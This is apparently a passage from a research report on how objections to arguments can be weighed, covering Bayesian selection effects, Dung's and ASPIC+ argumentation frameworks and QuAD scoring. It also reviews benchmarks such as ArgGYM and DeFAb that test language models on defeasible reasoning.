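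In its basic form, Gallow's rule never changes the probability of the background theories. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* objects that seeing a red hat should make us suspect a red light. In our example, the look raises the chance of a red light from 5% to 19%, as the right-hand column shows. Gallow anticipated this objection and offered an extended rule that lets evidence confirm or disconfirm the theories. Yablo (2026) continues the argument about rigidity in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, defending non-rigid updating for cases where we learn that something is true and also change our views about what makes it true.

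Weisberg's problem matters less for objections in a written argument, because the evidence is usually a statement, such as "the inspector's gauge gave a pass", and we can apply Bayes' rule to that. But the replies to Weisberg make the mathematics work by assuming that someone has already seen how the light, the look and the colour are connected. The rule won't help a person or model who hasn't noticed that connection.

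### Who chose the facts

In the cases so far, nobody has selected the evidence. The objections in an argument usually come from someone who went looking for them, which can change how strong they are as evidence.

Suppose a bridge has 100 entries in its maintenance record, of which 10 are unfavourable if the bridge is sound and 40 if it is unsound. We start with a 50% probability that it is sound. If we draw one entry at random and it is unfavourable, the ratio is 10% to 40%, so the probability falls to 20%. Now suppose instead that an advocate who wants the bridge closed searches the record and reads out one unfavourable entry. We were certain to hear one whether the record had 10 or 40, so the ratio is 1 and we should stay at 50%, even if it is the same entry we might have drawn at random.

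More unfavourable entries from the advocate don't change the probability that the bridge is sound unless there are more than a sound bridge would have. Three drawn at random would lower that probability to about 1%, but three chosen by the advocate leave it at 50%. An eleventh would prove that the bridge is unsound, since a sound one has only ten. The probability also depends on how thoroughly the advocate searched. If they had time to check only five random entries and found at least one unfavourable entry, it falls to 31%, because they would have had a 42% chance of finding one if the bridge were sound and a 93% chance if it were not.

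Selection doesn't weaken every objection. Suppose 30% of unsound bridges have a crack in a main girder on record, compared with 1% of sound ones, and that the advocate would certainly report a crack if there were one. Then a reported crack lowers the probability that the bridge is sound from 50% to about 3%, even though the advocate was looking for one. We should discount only the fact that the advocate found something to complain about, since they would have done so whether or not the bridge was sound.

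Probability theorists deal with selection by specifying a protocol, Glenn Shafer's term for the rules that govern what information someone will receive. Huber mentions the Monty Hall problem as one of the puzzles that protocols solve. In that problem, a game-show host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick. Since the contestant was always going to see an empty door, the chance that they picked the door with the prize stays at one in three.

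Readers rarely know the protocol a critic followed. They may not know whether the critic reported the worst fault or the first one found, how long the search took, or what else turned up. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* argues that filtered evidence also creates mathematical problems for Bayesians. Game theorists study whether a competing advocate can make up for the filtering, and AI researchers have tested how models handle true facts selected to mislead them.

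Readers rarely have the likelihoods either. An engineer might know how often sound bridges have unfavourable entries in their records, but most readers would have to guess, and the guess can determine the result. They can still ask whether they would have expected to hear this objection even if the conclusion were true. The answer is often enough to dismiss the repainting or take a crack seriously. Judging objections is much harder when they interact, because the force of each one then depends on which of the others are true, and ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways.

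## How do formal argumentation frameworks decide which attacks prevail?

Formal argumentation deals with interacting objections without a probability for every combination of facts. It starts from a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, then applies a fixed rule to decide which arguments to accept. An argument attacks another when it is directed against it, whether or not the attack prevails.

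In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out the formal argumentation framework that most later work builds on. He wanted to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best."

### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with an attack relation, which is a list of pairs of the form "X attacks Y". It is easy to draw as dots joined by arrows. Dung needs only a few definitions:

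- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, something in S attacks that attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The characteristic function, F, takes a set S and returns all the arguments that S defends.

The most cautious standard rule starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. The first application returns the arguments that nothing attacks, because the empty set can't defend any others. The second adds the arguments that those defend, and so on. F never drops an argument it returned in an earlier round, so in a finite framework the process has to stop. It stops at the grounded extension, which is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

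In the bridge example, A is the argument from the inspection, B is the miscalibrated gauge, C is the recalibration and D is the closure of the other bridge. B attacks A and C attacks B. D attacks nothing, because that bridge closed for repainting. The calculation is:

1. F(∅) = {C, D}, since nothing attacks C or D.
2. F({C, D}) = {A, C, D}, since A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C, D}) = {A, C, D}, so we stop.

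The rule accepts A, which is what we concluded informally. Now suppose someone objects that the recalibration certificate belongs to another gauge. Call this E. It attacks C, and nothing attacks E:

1. F(∅) = {D, E}.
2. F({D, E}) = {B, D, E}, since B's only attacker is C, and E attacks C.
3. F({B, D, E}) = {B, D, E}.

A is no longer accepted, although E only removes the reason for thinking that somebody recalibrated the gauge. E doesn't show that nobody did, and it contains no claim about the bridge.

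The grounded extension contains D in both calculations because nothing is wrong with D as a statement. But D doesn't attack anything, so adding fifty more statements like it wouldn't change whether A is accepted, whereas one more argument like E can. The order in which people raise the arguments doesn't matter, since F depends only on the list of arguments and attacks. So the rule avoids the mistakes of a judge who counts objections or remembers the last one best, as long as the list of attacks is right.

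### When two arguments attack each other

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. One argument concludes that he was a pacifist because Quakers usually are, and another concludes that he wasn't because Republicans usually aren't. Each argument attacks the other. Since both are attacked, F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. This agrees with Pollock's advice to believe neither of two equally reliable friends who disagree about the weather.

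Dung's alternative is the preferred extension, an admissible set that we can't enlarge without making it inadmissible. Each Nixon argument defends itself by attacking its attacker, so there are two preferred extensions with one argument in each. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that appears in at least one preferred extension, and a sceptical reasoner accepts only those that appear in all of them. In Nixon's case the sceptical reasoner accepts nothing, the same result as under the grounded rule.

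These two cautious approaches can still disagree. Suppose B, which attacks A, is the claim that the gauge was faulty during a nine o'clock inspection. One workshop log lists the gauge's repair at seven, and another lists the same repair at eight. The logs contradict each other, so they attack each other, and both attack B. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves the process no unattacked argument to start from. There are two preferred extensions, each containing A and one of the logs. A sceptical reasoner therefore accepts A, which is in both.

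I find the second answer more natural, since the gauge was working by nine whichever log is right. But if the contradiction makes us suspect that the workshop invents its logs, the grounded rule's cautious answer looks better. Someone would have to add that suspicion to the framework as a further argument attacking both logs.

A third argument can also break a deadlock between two others. In Dung's example, two people, A and B, whose countries are at war, argue over whose government is blocking negotiations. A blames B's government because it won't recognise A's. B replies that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. These two arguments attack each other. A then says that B's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This third argument attacks B's and nothing attacks it, so the first round of F accepts it and the next round accepts A's original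 argument.

Dung proved that all his rules give the same single answer if a framework contains no infinite chain of attacks, which for a finite framework means no loops. The bridge framework has no loops, so the choice of rule doesn't affect its answer. In *ArgRE*, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in a system where language models negotiate software requirements. When the models negotiated in pairs, the attacks formed no loops and the grounded and preferred rules agreed. When the system also checked for conflicts between the results of different pairs, loops appeared and the rules began to give different answers.

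### Where the attacks come from

Dung's theory gives arguments no internal structure, so nothing in it explains why B attacks A and D doesn't. ASPIC+ adds some of that structure by building arguments from premises and two kinds of rule (Modgil and Prakken, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*). A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. A defeasible rule only creates a presumption, such as that a bridge is safe if it passed inspection. Premises can also be certain or uncertain.

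ASPIC+ doesn't allow attacks on strict steps, because nobody can reasonably accept the premises of a strict rule and reject its conclusion. A rebutting attack has to target the conclusion of a defeasible step, and an undercutting attack has to target the step itself. ASPIC+ also has undermining attacks, which deny an uncertain premise. For example, "There was no inspection yesterday" undermines A. Pollock's 1986 definition of a defeater excluded this objection, but anybody judging a real dispute has to deal with objections like it.

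The user of ASPIC+ supplies a preference ordering over arguments. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the specific part of the argument it targets is strictly stronger than the attacker. Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a "defeat", though a third argument may still overrule the attacker. We then discard the unsuccessful attacks and apply one of Dung's rules to the rest.

Suppose a speck of rust suggests that a bridge is unsafe, and an inspection suggests that it is safe. If we rank the inspection higher, the rust doesn't successfully attack the inspection, and the grounded rule accepts that the bridge is safe. If we rank them equally, each successfully attacks the other, and the grounded rule accepts neither conclusion.

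In ASPIC+, undercutting attacks succeed whatever the preferences, which seems too generous. Suppose the only evidence against the gauge is a colleague's vague memory that it was slightly off last spring, and we have included a rule that leads from such memories to "the gauge was unreliable". That argument removes all the support the inspection provides, however careful the inspection was, unless someone produces an argument against the memory. Pollock's later systems would let us treat the memory as too weak to do this. In ASPIC+ we could leave out the rule, but then we would be deciding by hand that the objection doesn't count.

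### Last link or weakest link

It is usually easier to rank single premises and rules than whole arguments. Modgil and Prakken describe two ways to derive a preference ordering over arguments from these simpler rankings. The last-link ordering compares arguments by their final defeasible rules. The weakest-link ordering compares them by the weakest of all their uncertain premises and defeasible rules.

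Their example is about a professor who snores in a university library. I have numbered the rules by strength, with 3 the strongest:

| | Deny access | Allow access |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | This person snores (less certain) | This person is a professor (more certain) |
| First rule | Snoring is misbehaviour (1) | Professors may use the library (2) |
| Second rule | People who misbehave may not use the library (3) | – |
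| Last link | 3, so this argument wins | 2 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2, so this argument wins |

Some writers prefer the last-link answer here because they think the conflict is between two library rules about access, so the strength of the rule about what counts as misbehaviour is irrelevant.

Another example has the same structure. Someone was born in Scotland, so they are probably Scottish, so they probably like whisky. They also love fitness, so they probably don't like whisky. If we rank the premises and rules as before, the last-link ordering favours the conclusion that they like whisky, and the weakest-link ordering favours the conclusion that they don't. Here the weakest-link answer seems better, because doubt about whether the person is Scottish ought to carry over to whether they like whisky. Modgil and Prakken therefore suggest that last-link may suit legal and other normative rules,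 and weakest-link may suit reasoning about facts.

Many disputes don't fit that division because they mix factual and normative steps. An argument for closing a bridge might run from "a photograph shows a line on the girder" to "the girder is cracked" to "the rules require us to close it". The last step is normative and the others are factual. Even in the library example, last-link ignores how sure we are that the professor snored, although the case against the professor depends on it.

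### Strength by degrees

A grounded extension either contains an argument or doesn't, but other systems give each argument a score between 0 and 1, and consider supporting arguments as well as attacking ones. One of the best known is QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which Baroni and colleagues introduced in 2015 for comparing engineering designs. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' rankings of arguments against QuAD and found moderate agreement at best.

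Every argument *a* has a starting weight θ(*a*), and its final score σ(*a*) depends on the final scores of the arguments that attack or support it:

- With attackers only, σ(*a*) = θ(*a*) × the product of (1 − σ(*b*)) over all attackers *b*.
- With supporters only, σ(*a*) = 1 − (1 − θ(*a*)) × the product of (1 − σ(*c*)) over all supporters *c*.
- With both, σ(*a*) is the average of those two results.
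- With neither, σ(*a*) = θ(*a*).

We have to start from arguments that have no attackers or supporters and work forwards, so the method needs a framework without loops. If A, B and C in the bridge example all start at 0.5, then:

- σ(C) = 0.5
- σ(B) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- σ(A) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375

Without C, B would keep its score of 0.5 and A would fall to 0.25. So C undoes half of the damage that B does to A. Under Dung's rules C restores A completely, but under QuAD it does so only if C scores 1. Restoring A only partly is reasonable if we aren't sure that anyone recalibrated the gauge.

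A judge who follows QuAD can lose confidence in the bridge because of an objection with no force. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and has one supporter, a load test that scores 0.5. The supporters' formula raises A to 0.75. Now add an attacker that scores 0. It should make no difference, but because A now has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the 0.5 from the attackers' formula and the 0.75 from the supporters' formula, and A drops to 0.625.

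A later version called DF-QuAD fixes this. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives the formula, which combines the attackers' scores into one figure and the supporters' scores into another, then adjusts the starting weight according to the difference. An attacker that scores 0 adds nothing to the attackers' figure, so A stays at 0.75.

In both versions, weak objections accumulate. Ten attackers scoring 0.1 each would lower A's score from 0.5 to about 0.17, while a single attacker scoring 0.5 would lower it only to 0.25. That may be right if the ten are independent problems with a bridge, but it is wrong if they are ten descriptions of one problem, or ten minor complaints from an advocate who searched the whole maintenance record for them.

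### Which missing facts could matter

We rarely have all the arguments before we have to judge. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, by Odekerken, Borg and Bex, studies frameworks in which some arguments and attacks are certain and others may or may not be present. Each way of including or excluding the uncertain items is called a completion. In each completion, an argument is "in" if it is accepted under the chosen rule, "out" if an accepted argument attacks it, and "undecided" otherwise. An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion.

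Take A and B as certain and C, D and E as uncertain. There are eight completions, but D never affects A, so four cases cover them:

| | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Without C | A is out | A is out |
| With C | A is in | A is out |

A isn't stable, so it is worth finding out more. The researchers define a relevant update by looking for ways to make A's status certain while settling as few items as possible. Adding an item is relevant if it is part of at least one of these minimal ways. Odekerken, in *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, uses an equivalent test that is easier to apply. Adding an uncertain item U is relevant to an argument X's having a certain status if and only if there is a completion such that

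- X doesn't have that status without U, and
- X does have that status once we add U and change nothing else.

A similar test applies to removing an item. Adding C is relevant to A's being in because it takes us from the top left of the table to the bottom left, and adding E is relevant to A's being out because it takes us from there to the bottom right. D is irrelevant because adding or removing it never changes A's status.

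An uncertain item can become irrelevant as we learn more. If we discover that nobody recalibrated the gauge, only the top row remains. A is out either way, so there is no point in checking whose certificate it was. In *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, Xiong and Zhang (2025) consider the related question of whether a given set of arguments is an extension. They prove that the answer is stable exactly when every uncertain item is irrelevant. They also call an update strongly relevant if every route to a stable answer requires it. By analogy, adding C is strongly relevant to A's being in, since A can't be in without C. Adding E isn't strongly relevant to A's being out, since the absence of C is enough to keep A out.

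Of everything in formal argumentation, these definitions come closest to capturing the difference between a real objection and merely suggestive evidence. Before we know why the other bridge is closed, we can represent its closure as a certain argument D with an uncertain attack on A. The attack is then relevant, because in the completion with C and without E it decides whether A is in or out. Once we learn about the repainting, we remove the attack and D no longer matters. An objection that already has a good answer is also irrelevant. If C is certain and we have ruled out E, A is in whether or not we add B.

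This differs from the probabilistic account in the last section in two ways. First, an update is relevant only if it can change an argument's status, so a fact that should only make us slightly less confident is irrelevant. Second, one completion is enough to make an update relevant, however unlikely that completion is. If we include "the technician forged the certificate" among the uncertain arguments, with an attack on C, it will be relevant until somebody rules it out. Someone who wanted to delay a decision could do so for a long time by adding more possibilities like this.

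Stability has still been useful in an intake system for reports of online trade fraud, which checks for it so that it can stop asking questions when no answer could change the result. The system has been in use since September 2019, and hundreds of people use it every day. It relies on structured arguments like those of ASPIC+. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues study both stability and relevance for ASPIC+ in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*.

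### Limits

All these methods take the attacks as given. We got {A, C, D} for the bridge because we knew about the repainting and drew no arrow from D to A. Somebody who thought the closure was a good objection would have drawn that arrow, and the same calculation would then have rejected A. ASPIC+ helps by making us state the rule that leads from the closure to a conclusion about this bridge, but we still have to decide whether to include that rule.

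The negotiation system of Cheng and colleagues uses fixed rules to assign some attacks automatically. Every critique attacks the proposal it criticises, and every refinement attacks both the critique and the original proposal. A language model adds further attacks if it is confident enough. Under the fixed rules alone, a criticised proposal can never be accepted in its original form, however poor the critique, because either the critique stands and defeats it or a refinement replaces them both. This may suit negotiations, where the aim is to improve the proposals, but it would be a bad way to judge whether a criticism is correct.

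Han and colleagues let models decide which pieces of evidence contradict each other and how credible each piece is. For each contradictory pair, they then draw an arrow from the more credible piece to the less credible one. If both are equally credible, there is no arrow, so both can end up in the grounded extension despite the contradiction. The two Nixon arguments, by contrast, attack each other and are both left out. The damage is limited because another model sees all the evidence and makes the final decision. Adding formal argumentation doesn't guarantee better judgements, though. In Han and colleagues' tests, an earlier method called ArgLLM predicted about 65% of debate outcomes correctly, compared with 74% when they simply asked the model.

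Even when the attacks are mapped correctly, the result can depend on the choice of rule, and some rules leave the real decision open. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who can start treatment X, start treatment Y or wait for more data. It uses the stable rule, which selects conflict-free sets of arguments that attack every argument outside them. Three sets qualify, one for each option, so each option belongs to a coherent position, but the rule doesn't determine which to choose. In other frameworks no set qualifies, as when three witnesses' testimonies form a cycle in which each attacks the next.

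The last limit is the time needed to compute the answer. The grounded extension is quick to compute, because each round only requires checking attackers and their attackers, and the number of rounds that add something can't exceed the number of arguments. Checking whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension can be much harder. Fichte and colleagues use a standard translation that shows why, by turning a logical formula into a framework. Each variable becomes two arguments, "true" and "false", that attack each other. Each condition in the formula becomes an argument that attacks the claim that the whole formula holds, and each "true" or "false" argument attacks the conditions it satisfies. Some admissible set then contains the claim exactly when some choice of values satisfies every condition. Thirty variables allow more than a billion choices, and no known method is fast for every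 formula.

Uncertainty makes even the grounded rule hard to compute. Twenty independent uncertain arguments give about a million completions, and Odekerken, Borg and Bex prove that testing relevance under the grounded rule is NP-complete, like the problem about formulas. The same test is even harder under the preferred rule. For infinite frameworks, Xu and Luo (2026) show in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* that no program can always tell whether the grounded extension is empty, even when each argument has only finitely many attackers.

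These results describe the worst case. Odekerken's programs for finding relevant updates gave promising results on inputs with many uncertain arguments and attacks, and a person can work out a debate with a dozen arguments by hand.

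## Can models work out the result when the attacks are written down?

A program can compute a grounded extension exactly, but a language model that answers an objection or judges a debate usually has to work out the result itself. Researchers can test this skill separately by giving the model all the arguments and the rules and preferences that determine which attacks succeed, so that it doesn't have to decide whether an objection is relevant. Failing such a test would suggest that a model may also do badly in ordinary disputes, although most of those are much smaller than the test puzzles.

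### ArgGYM

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind with twelve tasks, all based on ASPIC+. A program generates each theory from premises and rules with meaningless names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. For example, the rule "bw7 => lp5" means that bw7 creates a presumption in favour of lp5. A solver then computes the correct answer. In a check on 11,400 theories, a second, independently written solver gave every claim the same status as the first.

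The test has 1,440 problems, or 120 for each task, spread over fifteen levels of increasingly rich structure. Half use the last-link ordering and half use the weakest-link ordering. In six of the tasks the model has to analyse a theory. The table shows how the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort, did on these:

| Task | What the model must do | Fully correct | Partial score (out of 100) |
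|---|---|---|---|
| Formalization | Turn an English description into a theory that gives the same results | 99.2% | 97.5 |
| Claim chain | List everything that supports an accepted claim, in a workable order | 85.8% | 94.3 |
| Defeat diagnosis | Find every point at which the support for a claim fails, and say why | 57.5% | 93.6 |
| Status query | Say whether each of several claims is accepted, overruled or undecided under the grounded rule | 61.7% | 97.1 |
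| Semantics query | Do the same under a stated rule, which may be grounded, preferred or another | 98.3% | 99.8 |
| Perturbation | Say which claims change status after an update, and how | 86.7% | 98.3 |

(The partial score for formalization also rewards resemblance to the original theory, so it can be lower than the share of fully correct answers.)

In the other six tasks, the model must change a theory, for example by adding rules or preferences so that an accepted claim becomes overruled. The solver runs the changed theory, so the model can succeed with a solution that nobody anticipated.

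These building tasks show less about whether models can judge objections than their names suggest. In one problem, the claim au0 is accepted, and the model must get its opposite accepted instead. The reference solution adds two strict rules, one of which states that gv9 guarantees the opposite of au0. Nothing in the theory supports that rule. The equivalent in the bridge argument would be adding a rule that green bridges are always unsafe. The model has to work out what would follow from the new rule, but doesn't have to judge whether the rule should be accepted.

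The length limit also makes these scores harder to interpret. A solution fails if it has more than twice as many additions as the shortest one the generator found. When Deveci and colleagues posed the same 120 counter-argument problems but also allowed strict rules, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. Strict rules made shorter solutions possible, which lowered the limit. If the shortest solution drops from four additions to three, for instance, a working solution with seven additions no longer passes. Other models improved when they could use strict rules, so the lower limit doesn't explain all the changes in scores.

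Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 18 models, getting 82.4% of the problems fully right across all twelve tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with 62.9%, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 45.0%. The smallest model got none fully right. Deveci and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's openly released models but none of its proprietary GPT models and no Claude models, so the results don't show how well the strongest current systems do.

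### Finding where an argument fails

Defeat diagnosis is the task closest to the subject of this report. The model is given a theory and a claim that the theory ultimately doesn't support. It must give the claim's status and list every point at which the support fails, along with the defeater responsible and its kind. If another argument attacks the defeater but is itself defeated, the model must also name the rule that protects the defeater. In the bridge example, it would have to say that the miscalibrated gauge (B) undercuts the inspection, and that B survives because the certificate for the wrong gauge (E) defeats the claim of recalibration (C).

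In one problem from level 5, the claim is im1 and the correct answer is "overruled", with three points of failure:

- The premise fl4 fails because the theory also contains its opposite and prefers the opposite.
- The rule so1 fails because the rule ze6 undercuts it, and ze6 survives an attack because of si5.
- The conclusion cs7 fails because the rule vo7 rebuts it, and vo7 survives an attack because of pu0.

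The partial score for a problem like this is

0.60 × failure points + 0.15 × status + 0.25 × survival reasons

The status scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other two figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model found. Suppose a model gets the status and all three failure points right but leaves out pu0. Its F1 score for survival reasons is 0.67, so its partial score is 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.92. The answer still does not count as fully correct, because that requires every item to match.

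This explains how Gemini 3.8 Flash could average 93.6 on diagnosis with only 57.5% of its answers fully correct. The rest must have averaged about 85, so they were mostly right. But one missing item can matter a great deal, because an argument with three weak points is still defeated if someone fixes only two of them.

More reasoning raised the best model's overall score from 61.5% at low effort to 82.4% at high effort, but its score on diagnosis was 57.5% at low, medium and high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on diagnosis, with 60.8%. This plateau could mean that some problems are too hard for these models, or that the models consistently interpret part of the instructions differently from the scorer. Deveci and colleagues classified the failures of several other models, but not Gemini's. About three quarters of those models' failed diagnoses contained a wrong judgement, and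 most of the rest left something out.

### Are the mistakes spread evenly?

Counting a problem as correct only when every claim is judged correctly can make a good model look bad. If a model judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every claim right in only about 35% of problems with ten claims. Low scores on whole problems might therefore come only from occasional random mistakes.

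Deveci and colleagues checked whether models' mistakes on the status query are independent, using 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting. They divided the fifteen levels into three bands and predicted how many whole problems each model would solve in each band if its mistakes were independent. Models solved at least one problem in 47 cases, and in 45 of these they solved more than predicted, up to 12.5 times as many. So the mistakes cluster in particular problems. This could be because some problems are harder, or because one early mistake leads to others in the same problem, and the check doesn't show which. It also didn't include Gemini or any of the other tasks.

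Models made more mistakes about claims that depend on a long series of steps, and usually about undecided claims too. The number of claims in the question made little difference. Mistakes about undecided claims are worrying in a judge, because those claims include deadlocks, where Pollock advises believing neither side. A judge who can't recognise a deadlock will pick a winner without good reason.

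Performance also fell as the theories became more complex. Between the first five levels and the last five, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 88.1% to 76.5% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 57.5% to 35.0%. One Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 72.5% to 10.0% on the status query, but its partial score reflected little of that decline, falling only from 95.1 to 84.5.

### Changing how arguments are compared

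Most models did better with the last-link ordering than with the weakest-link ordering. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, got 92.9% of the last-link problems right and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones. The weakest-link ordering is probably harder because the model has to keep track of more of each argument.

However, the two sets contain different theories, so the ordering may not explain the whole gap. To check, Deveci and colleagues took 60 weakest-link status problems and posed them again under last-link. A small Qwen model's score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching 60 other problems from last-link to weakest-link lowered its score from 23.3% to 20.0%, which could easily be chance. Some results were higher under weakest-link. On defeat diagnosis, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.3% under weakest-link and 28.3% under last-link.

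A good score under one ordering doesn't guarantee a good score under the other, so anyone who wants a model to judge debates has reason to state how it should compare arguments and then test it under that rule.

### What training improves

Since the solver can check any answer, it can also provide the reward for training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on newly generated problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A fully correct answer earned full reward, and on four of the analysis tasks a partly correct answer earned some. They then tested the model on 1,440 problems that it had not seen:

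| Fully correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six building tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Levels 13–15, which training left out | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The model improved even at levels above any in its training, so it didn't just memorise the kinds of problem it had practised. But it became far better at changing a result than at explaining one. This may be because it can learn a few additions that usually change a result, whereas explaining one requires tracing the whole theory. Defeat diagnosis was one of the four tasks with partial rewards, but the main gains in analysis were on the other three.

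The model had almost no rewarded answers to learn from on problems where it had to change a result by adding preferences under the weakest-link ordering. Only 1 of the 2,480 answers it produced for these problems in training earned a reward, and it solved none of them after training.

The training helped only slightly on other tests. The model gained 1.1 percentage points on BoardgameQA, where contradictory information comes with stated priorities, and 1.4 on LogicNMR, which uses explicit default rules. It already scored above 92% on both before training. It gained 2.0 points on δ-NLI, which tests whether new information strengthens or weakens an everyday inference, partly because it produced readable answers more often. On Belief-R, which tests whether models give up earlier conclusions when new evidence requires it, the model almost never gave them up, before or after training.

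This last result suggests that working out from written attacks that an argument is defeated is a partly separate skill from acting on that defeat. The tests in *DERELAB* (2026) also suggest this, since several models recognised that an update weakened a hypothesis but kept their conclusion.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, had already trained models on Dung's simpler frameworks. They generated 60,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems with 6 to 25 arguments each. Each training problem came with a step-by-step explanation of the grounded calculation. The models also had to find the consistent ways to settle any arguments that this calculation left undecided. In one example, arguments 3 and 8 attack each other and 3 also attacks 5, so the model can accept 3 and reject 5 and 8, or the reverse.

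Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 with and without such step-by-step explanations. The versions trained with explanations did better on new problems than those trained only on questions and answers, but only marginally better than prompting a model without this training. Both models are now old, and ArgGYM is a better guide to what recent models can do.

### How far should an exception reach?

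An objection that defeats one argument may affect others differently. If a gauge was faulty on Tuesday, this undercuts the pass for every bridge the inspector tested with it that day, but not for a bridge tested with another gauge.

Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez designed *DeFAb* (released June 2026, paper revised October) to test this kind of judgement with theories based on the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes and their products do. In some tasks, the model must supply a missing fact or rule. In others, an observation contradicts one of the theory's predictions, and the model must add an exception that withdraws that prediction and keeps all the others. The exception doesn't have to establish the opposite, so an undercutting defeater is enough.

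GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 test tasks with both of Cooper and colleagues' prompts. The other four models failed 1,054 times in total, but only 36 of those failures were wrong answers in a valid format. In the rest, the model broke the format or hit its length limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one prompt and all 336 with the other, and all its failures were format violations, so a low score on a formal test can have very little to do with reasoning.

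A perfect score doesn't mean much here either, because simple programs also solved every task by a shortcut. Cooper and colleagues explain the shortcut with a theory that birds fly and an observation of a penguin that doesn't. The best repair is an exception for penguins. An exception for all birds would fail the test because it would wrongly withdraw good predictions. But an exception for this one penguin would pass, even though the theory would still predict that the next penguin will fly. A model can therefore pass by removing one prediction without damaging the others, even if it doesn't recognise which other cases are alike.

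Cooper and colleagues have designed a stricter version in which an exception must also cover the other relevant cases. They are still building it, so there are no results yet.

### Letting a program do the calculation

A program can solve every problem in ArgGYM and DeFAb, so an obvious solution is to have a model read the text and a program work out the result. Han and colleagues describe four stages that such systems share:

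1. Identify the arguments and how they are related.
2. Rate their strength or decide which ones take priority.
3. Compute which arguments stand, or how strong each one is in the end.
4. Turn this into a decision.

Usually a model does the first two stages and a program does the third. In ArgLLM, for example, a model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates them, and a program combines the ratings into a score for the claim. In LLM-ASPIC+, a model extracts rules and priorities from the text, a program finds the grounded extension, and a model uses that extension to give the final answer. ARGUS takes a model's explanation of its own answer and represents it as one of Dung's frameworks. According to Deveci and colleagues, when new evidence changes what the explanation should support, the system computes the smallest repair.

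These systems don't reliably beat just asking a model, as ArgLLM's result in the last section suggested. Han and colleagues compared several methods, including their own, Qnt-Arg, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions. In Qnt-Arg, a model writes arguments from each speaker's perspective, then rates how good each argument is and, separately, how well it supports or attacks its target. A "decision model", which returns probabilities instead of text, reads the transcript and makes a first guess at the answer. A program then adjusts this guess based on the arguments.

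| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg without the first guess or separate ratings | 72.4% |
| Language model reads the transcript and answers | 74.4% |
| Qnt-Arg without the first guess | 74.8% |
| Language model answers from Qnt-Arg's arguments, ratings and first guess | 75.1% |
| Decision model reads the transcript and answers | 77.0% |
| Full Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |

The full method beats the decision model by only 1.4 points, so most of its accuracy comes from that model's first guess. The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, adding the arguments corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

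These questions are also an imperfect test of whether an objection is sound. They are about outcomes, such as which side won over more of an audience or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and the side with the better argument can lose. A method that correctly rejected a bad but persuasive objection might therefore score worse.

The results on fact-checking are mixed too. ArgRAG, which builds a graph from retrieved passages, was less accurate than a model that only read the same passages. On one set of claims, it scored 63.5%, compared with 76.5% for the model. Han and colleagues' other method, Qlt-Arg, lets more credible passages attack less credible ones, as described in the last section. In all six comparisons, its best configuration for general use beat the model that only read the passages, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

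One question that Qlt-Arg answered correctly was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline suggested that it had, but the article said the injury was a tear caused by violent vomiting. A model given the passages answered yes. Qlt-Arg's decision model gave the article a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article defeated the headline and the final answer was no. The calculation was easy once the system had detected the contradiction and given the right passage the higher score.

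When the system used ten passages, the grounded extension contained all ten for 73% to 94% of the claims, depending on the dataset. In those cases, the only information the program passed to the final model was that every passage was acceptable, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Misreading and miscalculating

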